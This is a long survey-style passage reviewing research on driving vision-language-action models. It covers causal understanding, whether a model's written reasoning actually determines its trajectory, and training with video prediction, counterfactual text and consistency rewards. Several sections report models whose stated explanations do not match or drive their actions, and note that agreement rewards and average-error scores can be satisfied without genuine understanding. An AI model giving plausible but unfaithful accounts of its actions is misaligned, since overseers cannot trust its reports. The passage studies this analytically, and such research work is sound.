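### Hiding the cause of a crash

Oh and Lee tested causal understanding more directly by changing the video. They fine-tuned five open models (1 to 7 billion parameters) on accident footage to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. Then they hid the object that causes the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background in frames from before the collision.

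People changed their decision mainly when the cause was hidden, but the models did not make this distinction. One version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 45.7% of cases when the cause was hidden, 45.7% when an irrelevant object was hidden, and 45.8% when background was hidden. The test covered 16 versions of the five models, half of them trained to write out counterfactual reasoning before deciding. Hiding the cause never changed a version's decisions more than five percentage points more often than hiding an irrelevant object did, and in eight versions it changed them less often.

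These rates are high for a patch of background, which suggests that the decisions were unstable. If a model sometimes changes its decision on the same unaltered video, that noise could hide a real response to the cause. Before any training on counterfactual reasoning, the models also chose to stop in only 17% to 22% of the cases that called for it. A model that doesn't detect a hazard is unlikely to change its decision when the hazard is removed. The result is good evidence that these models do not act on the causes of accidents, but it can't show whether they fail to understand the cause or fail to detect it.

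### Before and after the clip

A model that understands causes should also be able to work out what happened just before a video begins or what will happen after it ends. *SCP* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, Findings of CVPR 2026) tests this with SCP-Bench, a set of 2,500 multiple-choice questions on 1,181 clips. The models see only the part of a clip before or after a cut and answer questions about the rest. The clips cover six kinds of scene, including driving, sports and factory work, so the benchmark measures a more general ability than understanding driving.

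People scored 89.6%, and the best of the 23 models, GPT-5, scored 66.2%. GPT-5 may have led partly because it helped create the test. It helped select the clips and wrote the candidate questions and wrong options, which human annotators then reviewed. Larger models generally did better. Qwen3-VL scored 43.0% with 2 billion parameters and 61.0% with 235 billion.

The models made little use of how the scene was changing. Playing the clips backwards lowered the scores of four models by at most 2 points, and showing only the frame at the cut worked slightly better than showing the whole visible part. Three models with about 8 billion parameters were about as accurate on events more than five seconds after the cut as on events within two seconds. If they were predicting the future step by step, their errors should have built up with time.

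In one example, a child on a swing is approaching the camera, and the model has to predict what the swing will do at its closest point. Qwen3-VL predicted with 95% confidence that the swing would continue forwards, and gave inertia as the reason. GPT-5 correctly predicted that it would slow, stop and swing back.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning limits the models more than perception does. Their main evidence is that three small models averaged 52.4% when shown the missing part of the video, and 44.6% when given only written descriptions of the visible part. But the same models averaged 47.3% under normal conditions, so seeing what happened raised their average by only 5 points and left them far below the human score. Most of their errors remained even when there was nothing left to predict, which suggests that the models have trouble understanding the video or the question.

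## Does the stated reasoning determine the trajectory?

Many VLAs write a short explanation before they output a trajectory, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." The explanation is plausible if it would convince a reader, and faithful if it describes what led the model to that trajectory. A plausible explanation may still be unfaithful, just as people sometimes act out of habit and then give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with what they did.

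Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define faithfulness by an intervention. Suppose a model writes that it will keep its lane, and researchers overwrite this with "turn right" while leaving the camera images and everything else unchanged. A faithful model must now plan a right turn. In the notation of the causal hierarchy, the researchers look at

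P(trajectory | do(text = "turn right"), images)

The strictest requirement is that the images may affect the trajectory only through the text. That would make driving difficult, because a sentence or two can't give the exact position of the kerb. A more practical requirement is that the text determines the manoeuvre and the images supply the details.

### Why agreement is not enough

It is easier to check whether the text and the trajectory agree than whether the text determines the trajectory, but they can agree without either influencing the other. If a pedestrian steps out, the same image can lead the model both to write "stop" and to plan a stop. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that some driving models produce the text and the trajectory from shared visual features, so the text may only justify the action afterwards.

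*Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed the sensor input of Alpamayo-R1, the predecessor of Alpamayo-1.5. When the disturbance changed the model's explanation, the trajectory moved by 21.8 m on average, compared with 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same. The explanation may steer the vehicle, but a severe disturbance could also have changed the explanation and the trajectory separately. To find out, researchers have to change only the explanation.

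Good performance doesn't show whether the stated reasoning determines the trajectory either. *RFEval* (2026), which makes such edits to general-purpose reasoning models, concludes that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning.

### Five ways to change the text

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four VLAs. The text reaches the trajectory differently in each design:

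- **AutoVLA** writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with tokens that stand for small movements of the vehicle.
- **ORION** answers three questions about the scene, then passes the activation of a single planning token to a separate planner.
- **Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5** write one sentence. A separate decoder then computes the trajectory from the activations for both the images and the sentence.

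The researchers made five kinds of edit:

- **Delete:** remove the text.
- **Filler:** replace it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
- **Swap:** replace the decision with a real one from another scene.
- **Rewrite:** have a language model reverse the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right.
- **Negate:** use a fixed template to deny the reason for the decision, for example by stating that the path is clear and there is no need to stop.

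A model may react to any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect = distance(edited, original) − distance(paraphrased, original)

The distance is the ADE between two trajectories from the same model, so it measures how much the plan changed, not how good it was. They inserted the original and edited text by the same method and used the same random seed for both. For comparison, they also measured how far each trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras.

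They used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 real driving events from PhysicalAI-AV, an Nvidia dataset. The table gives the average effects in metres.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
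| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence and form of the text mattered more than its content. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler had on average 16% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while changing its meaning had 3%. The content still had some effect, since rewriting AutoVLA's decision had at least half the effect of replacing the text with filler.

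Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its reasoning sentence barely changed the trajectory, but changing the sentence's meaning had 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Rewriting the decision affected Alpamayo-R1 almost as strongly, at 15%, but the other two changes of meaning had almost no effect on it.

Manalu and colleagues interpret even the largest of these effects as weak. Whether they are weak depends on the edit. Changing a nudge from left to right may require moving the path by only a metre or so. But if a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, continuing instead of braking at 5 m/s² changes the trajectory by an average of 23 m over the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo-1.5 plans ahead. An average effect of 0.64 m could therefore be close to the full change required for small nudges, but it is far too small for edits that change whether the vehicle stops. The averages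 combine both kinds of edit and don't show whether the trajectory moved in the direction the new text described.

### Left, right and bends in the road

The researchers also used an image-editing model to erase from the images the object given as the reason in a driving model's output, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. They erased 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, then ran each model again to generate new reasoning and a new trajectory.

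The new reasoning never mentioned the missing object, so the text depends on the images. The trajectory did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. After the edit, its stated plan was to nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but do not report how often they occur.

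The next test used unedited scenes to compare each model's stated direction with the side on which its trajectory ended. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes (89%). Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), about the rate expected by chance.

The Alpamayo figures probably understate how well the trajectories follow the stated reasoning, because a trajectory can end on the right when the road bends right. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left and its trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of its initial heading. Relative to the lane, the vehicle had moved left as stated, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. Bends matter less for large turns, and AutoVLA's "left" and "right"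 trajectories on DriveLM ended a median of 7 m apart, compared with 1 cm for Alpamayo-1.5.

Yu and colleagues checked 100 of Alpamayo-1.5's explanations, using the video and a bird's-eye view of the trajectory, and judged that 74 matched the trajectory. The explanations covered changes of speed as well as direction. The researchers had already excluded 50 others that were unsafe, incoherent or unsupported by the images. Although one person labelled most of the examples, the result suggests that the model's trajectories usually match its explanations, with frequent exceptions.

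The high agreement between AutoVLA's text and its trajectory also does not show that the text determines the trajectory. The model receives a driving instruction as input, and an instruction to turn left could lead it both to write "left" and to steer left. That would explain why the text matched the trajectory so well even though changing the text had little effect.

### A pedestrian who exists only in the text

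*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study by Uber, tested ORION and the two Alpamayo models in CARLA. It measured how well the models' text matched their driving, then replaced the text and recorded which way the trajectory changed. As a control, it reinserted each model's own text, which left the Alpamayo trajectories identical and changed ORION's by less than 2 mm.

ORION seemed the most faithful before the researchers changed anything. Its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed agreed with its action 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. It did worse on the accuracy of its text. When a pedestrian was in its lane, ORION mentioned nonexistent things in about half to nearly three quarters of cases, and 14% of the answer sets the researchers inspected contradicted themselves.

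One experiment tested how ORION's text affects the path it plans on an empty city street. The researchers took one text that ORION had written itself while braking. It described a clear street with a stationary car 30 m ahead and recommended keeping the current speed. They wrote a second text in ORION's format that placed a pedestrian in the lane 10 m ahead and ended with an instruction to slow down and stop. They inserted each text throughout the drive and compared the planned path with the one ORION planned from its usual text.

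ORION averaged 6.45 m/s (23 km/h) on this street. At that speed it would travel 19 m in three seconds, so to stop before reaching a pedestrian 10 m ahead, it would have to plan a path at least 9 m shorter. The table shows the results.

| Inserted text | Change in planned distance after 3 s |
|---|---|
| ORION's own text, recommending steady speed | −0.43 m |
| The same words in random order | −0.42 m |
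| The word "depicts" repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| The word "depicts" 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m |
| Pedestrian in the lane, slow down and stop | +0.19 m |
| Red light, slow down and stop | +0.22 m |
| Clear road, accelerate | +0.17 m |

The pedestrian text made the planned path slightly longer, while a text recommending steady speed made it shorter. Shuffling the words barely changed the effect, and a meaningless repeated word had a stronger effect. When the vehicle followed the planned paths, the pedestrian text raised its average speed to 8.17 m/s.

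The text therefore influenced ORION's trajectory, but not through its meaning. The agreement the researchers first saw between the two must have come mainly from something that affected both, most likely the images.

### When the text overrides the cameras

Alpamayo-1.5's planned path changed in line with the meaning of the stated reasoning. On the same street, the sentence "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by 0.39 m. A similar sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 m, and one that called for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 m. The path changed in the same directions on a suburban road. Alpamayo-R1's path also changed in the right directions, but only by 0.04 to 0.07 m.

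These changes are small for a single plan, but a vehicle replans many times a second, and each new plan starts from a lower speed. After 5.9 seconds of driving with the sentence about the stationary car, Alpamayo-1.5 had travelled 20.1 m less than normal. That equals steady braking at about 1.2 m/s², much gentler than the 5 m/s² in the collision example.

Nguyen and colleagues also placed obstacles in the simulated road while inserting a false sentence that the road was clear and the vehicle should accelerate. Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped when it used its own text. With the false sentence, it still stopped for a car that filled the lane, but it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The researchers conclude that the text can override the camera input when an obstacle is visually inconspicuous. With only four trials per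 case, the difference between the two pedestrian positions could easily be chance, but the contrast with the car is clearer.

Despite this influence, Alpamayo-1.5's text and actions often disagreed. They matched only 13% of the time when the vehicle was 10 to 20 m from a stopped car in its lane. The researchers explain that the model braked early and kept writing "slow down" after the vehicle had almost stopped. Some of the disagreement may also come from the measure, which classified nearly every Alpamayo action at speeds between 2 and 4 m/s as holding speed, although the vehicle had to pass through that range whenever it sped up or slowed down.

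### Does the architecture explain the difference?

In both studies, changing the meaning of the reasoning text had little reliable effect on ORION, and Alpamayo-1.5 responded more consistently than Alpamayo-R1. Both studies also found that agreement between text and trajectory is a poor guide to how much the text influences the trajectory, since the models whose text best matched their driving responded least to its content.

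Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning "strongly causal", while Manalu and colleagues include the model in their overall finding of weak coupling. Much of this difference comes from how they measure the effect. Nguyen and colleagues divide the average effect by its variation and get values of about 1 for the braking texts, which shows that the effect is consistent but not that it is large in metres. Manalu and colleagues compare it with the effect of blanking the cameras, a far more drastic change.

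Testing in simulation may explain some of the rest. The Alpamayo models were trained on real footage, so CARLA's images differ from their training data. Nguyen and colleagues expect that this difference made the text more influential than it would be on a real road. But Manalu and colleagues found an effect with real images too, so the difference can't be the whole explanation.

Chembu and colleagues tested Alpamayo-1.5 on one scene and found no effect. They suggest that driving VLAs produce their reasoning in parallel with the trajectory. This suggestion does not fit the results from hundreds of other scenes or Alpamayo's design, in which the decoder receives the activations for the text.

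Text affected the trajectory most in Alpamayo-1.5, which computes the trajectory with a separate decoder. The content of the text had little effect in AutoVLA, which writes the trajectory after the text in the same sequence. One might expect the reverse. ORION's planner receives everything through one planning token, which could lose detail, but a repeated word still changed its speed.

A model's architecture can prevent its stated reasoning from influencing the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues excluded OmniDrive from their tests because its planner does not use the reasoning. But connecting the text to the trajectory does not ensure that the model learns to use the connection. The two Alpamayo models share a design but behave differently, which suggests that training matters. According to Manalu and colleagues, the only difference is that Alpamayo-1.5 went through reinforcement learning,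 which can include rewards for consistency between text and action. Nguyen and colleagues report that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison can't show which difference changed the behavior.

### Reasoning that helps without steering

Defenders of stated reasoning can accept these findings and still argue that it is useful. Training a model to write explanations may make it better at detecting what matters on the road, even if no single explanation determines what the vehicle does. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves performance, and treat this as separate from faithfulness.

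They compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning, and an annotator judged whether each explanation fitted the scene. The trajectories often improved even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. So the model's driving could improve without better explanations, but this doesn't show that writing explanations had helped.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested that more directly. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter VLM on about 50,000 samples of real driving, with and without explanations. In simulation, the version that wrote explanations scored 92.4 out of 100 and the version that did not scored 92.6. The first had slightly fewer collisions, 2.15% compared with 2.55%. Inserting a contradictory decision into the explanations lowered the score only to 92.2. (Manalu and colleagues describe this study as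 having made no such edit, but its current version includes one.)

This is evidence against a large benefit from training on explanations, but explanations had little chance to help in this test. A version with neither images nor explanations scored 92.5, so a model could do well by extrapolating from the vehicle's recent motion and its route. When the researchers removed the motion and route information from the version that wrote explanations, its score fell to 79.2. They did not fine-tune a comparable version without explanations, so it is unclear whether explanations help a model that must rely on its cameras.

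Rare hazards would better test the argument. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add fires, oncoming vehicles, falling cyclists and similar dangers to 66 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's text was appropriate in 16.9% of cases, and its trajectory was appropriate in 15.4%. Both were appropriate, and the text explained the action, in only 4.6%, or about three scenes. In one scene, the text described yielding to a cyclist, but the model steered without slowing down. The model had not been trained on generated images, which may have lowered all three figures.

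If the argument is right, it is a reason to train models to write explanations, but not to treat an explanation as a record of why the vehicle acted.

### Text the model has never seen

A model that always writes sensible text in training has not been exposed to blanks, filler or a reason that contradicts the images, so its response to these edits may reveal little about normal driving. This objection is serious for the deleted-text and filler results, because AutoVLA may have responded strongly to them only because the input was unfamiliar, not because it normally needs the text.

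The objection is weaker when the edits change the text's meaning. The swapped decisions were real text from other scenes, so their wording was not strange, and for AutoVLA they had some of the smallest effects in the study. Nguyen and colleagues matched their sentences to each model's style and length. The objection is weaker still for ORION, which responded similarly to its own text in the original order and in random order. A model that used the meaning should have responded differently to the two.

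However, even a familiar sentence becomes unusual when it contradicts the images, and the model may be right to ignore it. The edits therefore cannot always show whether a model ignores its reasoning or checks it against the cameras and rejects what is false. A fairer test would use scenes in which two manoeuvres are equally reasonable, such as passing a parked van or waiting behind it, and change the text from one to the other. The images would then give the model no reason to reject either text.

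## Can training supply what is missing?

Fine-tuning on speed labels taught Qwen3-VL to report a speed that its activations already contained. Teaching a model what its actions will lead to is harder, because a recording shows only what followed the one action the driver took. Developers have added to the training future video, reasoning about alternative actions, and written explanations of causes. They have mostly judged the results by driving performance, which can improve without a better world model.

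### Predicting the next frames

ADriver-I, the 2023 system, pairs a language model with a video generator. Mao and colleagues trained the two parts separately and connected them only when the system ran, so the language model never learned from errors in the predicted video. They list this as a drawback. It also means that ADriver-I's accurate control signals are not evidence that predicting the future helps a language model drive.

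Those control signals were easy to predict anyway. The language model received the three previous speeds and steering angles along with the images, and its average speed error on nuScenes was 0.072 m/s. A small network that received only the previous values had an error of 0.122 m/s. In the study's sample prompt, the three previous speeds are 2.948, 3.217 and 3.424 m/s. The correct answer is 3.63, and adding the last increase to the latest speed gives 3.631.

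Mao and colleagues give only examples of ADriver-I driving through video it generates itself, and they don't measure how well it drives there. They also warn that the generated frames can deteriorate when the controls change quickly, which is when a good prediction would matter most.

In *LMGenDrive* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the prediction task does train the language model. The training loss combines the error in the planned waypoints, the error in judging whether the vehicle has completed its instruction, and the error of a video generator:

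video error = E ‖ε_θ(z, c, t) − ε‖²

Training adds random noise ε to a compressed version of the true future frames, which gives z. The generator ε_θ then predicts the noise from z, the noising stage t and conditions c. The conditions include activations from the language model, so the generator predicts the noise more accurately if those activations contain information about what will happen next. The prediction error passes back through the activations and trains the language model to encode that information. After training, the vehicle can drive without running the generator.

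Shao and colleagues tested the system in CARLA on LangAuto, a benchmark in which the vehicle follows spoken-style instructions. The table shows the results when they removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 62.2 | 74.5% | 0.85 |
| No video prediction | 53.4 | 65.8% | 0.80 |
| No visual pretraining | 54.9 | 67.1% | 0.81 |
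| No multi-step training | 55.6 | 68.9% | 0.80 |
| No separate action queries | 58.7 | 70.4% | 0.84 |

Removing video prediction lowered LMGenDrive's score by 8.8 points, more than any other change. That drop is about two thirds of its lead over BEVDriver, the best earlier system in the comparison, which scored 48.9. This is good evidence that learning to predict video helped the system drive, although each score averages three evaluation runs and does not show how much results would vary if the researchers retrained the model.

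It is less clear that the model learned how scenes change. The multi-step stage of training feeds generated frames back in as input, so removing the generator must have changed that stage too. Skipping that stage alone lowered performance by 6.6 points. The generator also gives the language model much more detailed feedback about what roads look like than four waypoints do. Training a version to redraw the present frames instead of future ones would show how much of the gain came from that feedback alone.

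The predictions cover less than a second at a time. In the collision example, braking has changed the gap by only 2 m after 0.9 seconds. Training also compares the generated video only with the recording, so it never directly tests the model's prediction for a different action.

Shao and colleagues evaluated the videos with measures that compare the overall statistics of generated and real footage. A realistic video in which the wrong car brakes could still score well. In longer videos, they saw distant objects drift and other vehicles move inconsistently. They did not use probes or interventions to test whether the language model represented other vehicles' motion any better.

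### Training on alternative actions

OmniDrive (CVPR 2025) is a driving dataset that adds written counterfactual reasoning to the training text. According to Oh and Lee, this reasoning is mostly about interventions. OmniDrive's developers reported that training on the dataset improved driving performance, but the OmniDrive model came last on CausalDriveBench's questions, and its planner does not use the reasoning the model writes.

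*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia and two universities, connects the reasoning to the plan. The model first writes a list of timed "meta-actions", such as "accelerate" or "keep lane", for the next 6.4 seconds. It can then generate a critique of this plan and a corrected version before it produces a trajectory.

Peng and colleagues built the training examples from the model's own mistakes:

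1. They ran an earlier version of the model on recorded scenes, once with its own meta-actions and once with the correct ones filled in from the recording.
2. They kept the scenes where the correct meta-actions improved the trajectory and the model's own trajectory was more than 0.5 m off.
3. They had a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, explain why the human driver's plan was better and how to correct the model's plan.

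The model then learned to reproduce the explanation, the corrected plan and the trajectory. The training ignored errors in the first plan, so the model would not learn to repeat them.

The larger model was given the human's choice of plan before it generated its explanations, which therefore justify a known answer. The pipeline has no step that tests whether the rejected plan would have gone wrong in the way described, so a text could teach the right correction but give an invented reason for it.

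Peng and colleagues report up to 17.6% lower trajectory error and 20.5% fewer collisions than for a model trained only on trajectories. The collisions are between the predicted trajectory and the recorded paths of other road users, who can't react to it. The next table separates the effects of different parts of the training. The model produces six trajectories per scene, and the columns give the ADE of the best one and the average ADE of all six.

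| Version, without route information | Best of six | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories only | 0.928 m | 1.828 m |
| With meta-actions | 0.841 m | 1.622 m |
| With meta-actions and extra training on the selected scenes | 0.791 m | 1.504 m |
| With counterfactual reasoning when the model chooses | 0.765 m | 1.561 m |
| The same model with reasoning switched off | 0.790 m | 1.489 m |
| The same model with reasoning always on | 0.932 m | 2.114 m |

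Counterfactual training lowered the best-of-six error from 0.841 to 0.765 m. But extra training on the same selected scenes, without any counterfactual text, produced two thirds of that improvement, and its average error across the six trajectories was slightly lower. The best-of-six measure uses the recorded path to pick the closest trajectory, which a vehicle on the road cannot do. The text may have made the six trajectories more varied, which makes it more likely that one of them is close to the recorded path.

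A second round of counterfactual training reduced the average to 1.503 m, matching the version without counterfactual text. It also reduced how often the model reasoned, from 15% to 8% of cases. Peng and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to reason only when necessary, and they found that it reasoned more often in difficult scenes.

Forcing the model to reason every time made its plans worse. The overlap between its meta-actions and the human driver's fell from 0.913 to 0.857 after correction. A model that could predict the consequences of its plan should keep a good plan unchanged. This model learned to reason from scenes where the plan needed correcting, so it may have learned to always change a plan after criticizing it.

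Peng and colleagues also filled in the correct meta-actions in the plan, which cut the best-of-six error of the model without counterfactual training from 0.841 to 0.483 m. Those meta-actions came from the recorded future and revealed much of the answer, but the result shows that the trajectory depends strongly on the written plan. The researchers did not similarly change the content of the reasoning, for example by naming a different hazard, so it remains unclear whether the corrections depend on the reasons given for them.

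### More caution, but little more understanding

Oh and Lee tested counterfactual text more directly. They trained two versions of each of their five models on the accident footage. Both versions learned to state whether an accident occurs and whether it involves the ego vehicle, describe the scene, and give the decision. One version also learned to write a genuine counterfactual just before the decision, explaining how the accident could have been avoided if its cause had been absent.

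The table gives the share of correct decisions without and with the counterfactual text. The last column averages the results for stopping, slowing down and keeping speed, where random guessing would score 33.3%.

| Model | Should stop | Should keep speed | Average of three decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 20.4% → 26.2% | 78.0% → 67.2% | 42.5% → 39.4% |
| InternVL2-2B | 17.3% → 26.5% | 83.2% → 78.8% | 41.1% → 43.8% |
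| InternVL2.5-1B | 20.1% → 27.8% | 74.3% → 73.8% | 39.9% → 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.7% → 45.7% | 59.3% → 45.1% | 39.7% → 42.5% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 16.9% → 30.0% | 69.7% → 53.8% | 37.8% → 37.9% |

After training, every model was better at stopping when it should and worse at keeping its speed when it should. The averages changed by about three points at most, and one fell. The training mainly made the models more likely to stop, but not much better at recognizing when they should.

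The drawback of counterfactual training is clearer in videos without accidents. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 69% of them with the training, compared with 25% without it. Some extra caution may help a model that misses most of the cases where it should stop, but a car that brakes in two thirds of normal scenes would endanger the cars behind it.

Oh and Lee then checked whether the counterfactual text had changed what the models used in the video. They mapped which parts of the images influenced each word and compared those parts with the object that caused the accident. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B's decisions, the match scored 32.1% both with and without the training. This result and the masking test, in which hiding the cause had no special effect on the decision, support their claim that the models learned "what to say" rather than how to reason.

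The shift towards caution also persisted after reinforcement learning, which Oh and Lee take as evidence of a lasting change in the model. But their reinforcement learning penalized the model for moving far from its starting point, so some of the shift would probably have persisted anyway.

A test of ordinary driving compared models trained on OmniDrive's data with and without its counterfactual reasoning. The share of trajectories that moved at least 0.3 m to one side fell from 8.9% to 3.1%. In scenes where the human driver had moved sideways at least that far, the share fell from 17.9% to 6.0%.

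Oh and Lee suggest that this could explain the reported gains, because most driving in nuScenes is straight and a model that stays straight will often have a low error. Their figures only partly fit this explanation. The human drivers moved at least 0.3 m sideways in 45% of the test scenes, so both versions turned too little, and counterfactual training moved the model further from human behaviour. But small sideways movements add little to the average error, so making fewer of them does not necessarily worsen the score.

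Oh and Lee caution that these results from open models may not apply to specialized systems such as Counterfactual VLA, which criticizes a specific plan before acting on it. The models they tested explained an accident and then chose from three actions. Even so, Counterfactual VLA also received extra training on hard scenes, so a gain from the choice of data could easily be mistaken for a gain from counterfactual reasoning.

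### Rewarding agreement between reasons and actions

In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia trains a model on short explanations that link a cause to a decision. The paper criticizes earlier datasets for vague advice, such as "be cautious", and for explanations that mention things the driver could not yet have seen. To avoid the second problem, annotators first list possible causes using only the two seconds before a decision. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the decision from a fixed list, and write an explanation that uses only the causes already listed.

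This produced 700,000 video segments with explanations. People labelled roughly a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. Nvidia reports that the explanations scored 132.8% higher on causal relationships than free-form ones. GPT-5 also did the grading, and its grades matched human judgments 92% of the time. Still, neither an annotator nor GPT-5 can remove a suspected cause from a recording to see whether the driver would have braked anyway, so the explanations give the most plausible reason for braking, which is not always the real one.

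The model first learns to imitate the explanations and the human trajectories together, by maximizing

log p(explanation, trajectory | images, recent motion)

Reinforcement learning follows. The model produces several explanations and trajectories for the same scene, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has three parts:

- **Reasoning:** a large model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 by how well it matches the reference explanation.
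- **Agreement:** a program sorts the trajectory into simple manoeuvres and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The model receives 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise.
- **Trajectory:** the model loses reward for moving away from the human path, colliding or changing acceleration abruptly.

A model can earn the agreement reward even if its explanation does not cause its action. Both may follow from the same image, or the model may learn to describe whatever trajectory it was already going to produce. The program also checks only the manoeuvre, so a model that stops for a red light but says it stopped for a pedestrian still receives an agreement reward of 1. Only the reasoning grade can penalize that mistake.

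*Alpamayo-R1* reports these best-of-six errors over six seconds for the 0.5-billion-parameter version before reinforcement learning. All three models received the planned route and trained on the same dataset.

| Trained to produce | Ordinary scenes | Challenging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Meta-actions and trajectory | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Causal explanation and trajectory | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

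Training on explanations gave the lowest error, and the 12% improvement that Nvidia advertises was measured on challenging scenes. Training on meta-actions alone, which name the manoeuvre without giving a cause, produced about half of that improvement. The rest may come from learning causes or from the extra detail in the text. Nvidia could separate these two effects by training another version on explanations that pair the right decision with a cause from a different scene.

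In simulation, where the model controls the vehicle, *Alpamayo-R1* reports 35% fewer departures from the road and 25% fewer close encounters than the trajectory-only model. These tests are more demanding than comparing trajectories with recordings, but they used only 75 scenes, and other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the vehicle did. If the trajectory-only model had close encounters in 20 scenes, a 25% reduction would mean five fewer scenes.

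Nvidia also reports that reinforcement learning improved reasoning quality by 45% and agreement between reasoning and action by 37%. Reasoning quality was scored by a large model similar to the one that supplied the reward. Training optimized both quantities directly, so the gains show that the rewards worked as intended, but not that the explanations became more faithful.

### What independent tests found

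The independent tests of Alpamayo-R1 may not have used the version with these gains. Manalu and colleagues state that reinforcement learning distinguishes Alpamayo-1.5 from Alpamayo-R1, but Nvidia's paper describes it as part of Alpamayo-R1. If the version they tested was trained without reinforcement learning, its weak response to edited reasoning is not evidence against the agreement reward.

Alpamayo-1.5 is the better test, and its results are mixed. As Nvidia intended, its trajectory responded more consistently to edited reasoning than Alpamayo-R1's did. But Foutter and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could improve Alpamayo's trajectories without improving its explanations.

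Winter and colleagues' probes read another vehicle's speed better from Alpamayo-1.5 than from the general models, which is one hint that its training improved what it represents. Earlier exposure to the same recordings could also explain the gap. Without a version trained only on trajectories for comparison, the result doesn't show which part of the training helped.

No comparable independent tests of LMGenDrive or Counterfactual VLA were available to set beside their developers' results.

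### How a score can rise without better understanding

Most driving is uneventful, so a model can lower its average error by getting slightly better at continuing what the vehicle is already doing. Counterfactual VLA and Alpamayo both receive the vehicle's recent motion as input, which makes this easier.

Suppose a test has 100 scenes. In 99 of them the vehicle carries on at a steady speed, and the other is the collision example, in which the human driver braked. One model watches the traffic but estimates its own speed roughly. Its error is 0.5 m in the steady scenes and 2 m in the collision scene, where it brakes a little late. The other reads its speed perfectly and assumes that it will never change. Its error is 0.3 m in the steady scenes and 11.7 m in the collision scene, where it hits the car ahead. The average errors are

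watches the traffic: (99 × 0.5 + 2) / 100 = 0.52 m

assumes steady speed: (99 × 0.3 + 11.7) / 100 = 0.41 m

The model that crashes has the better score. Training on average error has the same weakness, because learning to watch the lead car would reduce the error in only one scene out of 100. The score could therefore improve while the model came to rely more on its speed input and less on the cameras. Cercola and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5 depended far more on its recent motion than on its cameras, which fits this pattern but does not show that training increased the dependence.

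Driving in simulation is a better test, since errors build up and a crash ends the run or lowers the score. But a model can still score well through habit. A cautious model may avoid collisions by slowing down everywhere, and a model tested on familiar kinds of route may never meet a situation where its habits fail. Scoring scenes that require a change of plan separately would expose some of these problems, but a model could still learn typical reactions to typical hazards without being able to predict the effects of its own actions.

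### An experiment on the world model itself

A convincing experiment would start from one base model and train several versions on the same scenes for the same number of steps. One would learn only trajectories. Another would also learn future frames, counterfactuals or causal explanations. A third would receive the same kind of extra material from the wrong scenes, to control for the effects of more text or video.

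The researchers would then test all the versions on pairs of simulated clips that end in the same image. Both clips end with the ego vehicle driving at 15 m/s, 25 m behind another car. The lead car is driving at 10 m/s in one clip and 15 m/s in the other, so the difference is visible only in the earlier frames. The model has to predict the gap after one second for each action.

| Lead car's speed | Ego vehicle keeps its speed | Ego vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² |
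|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 22.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 25 m | 27.5 m |

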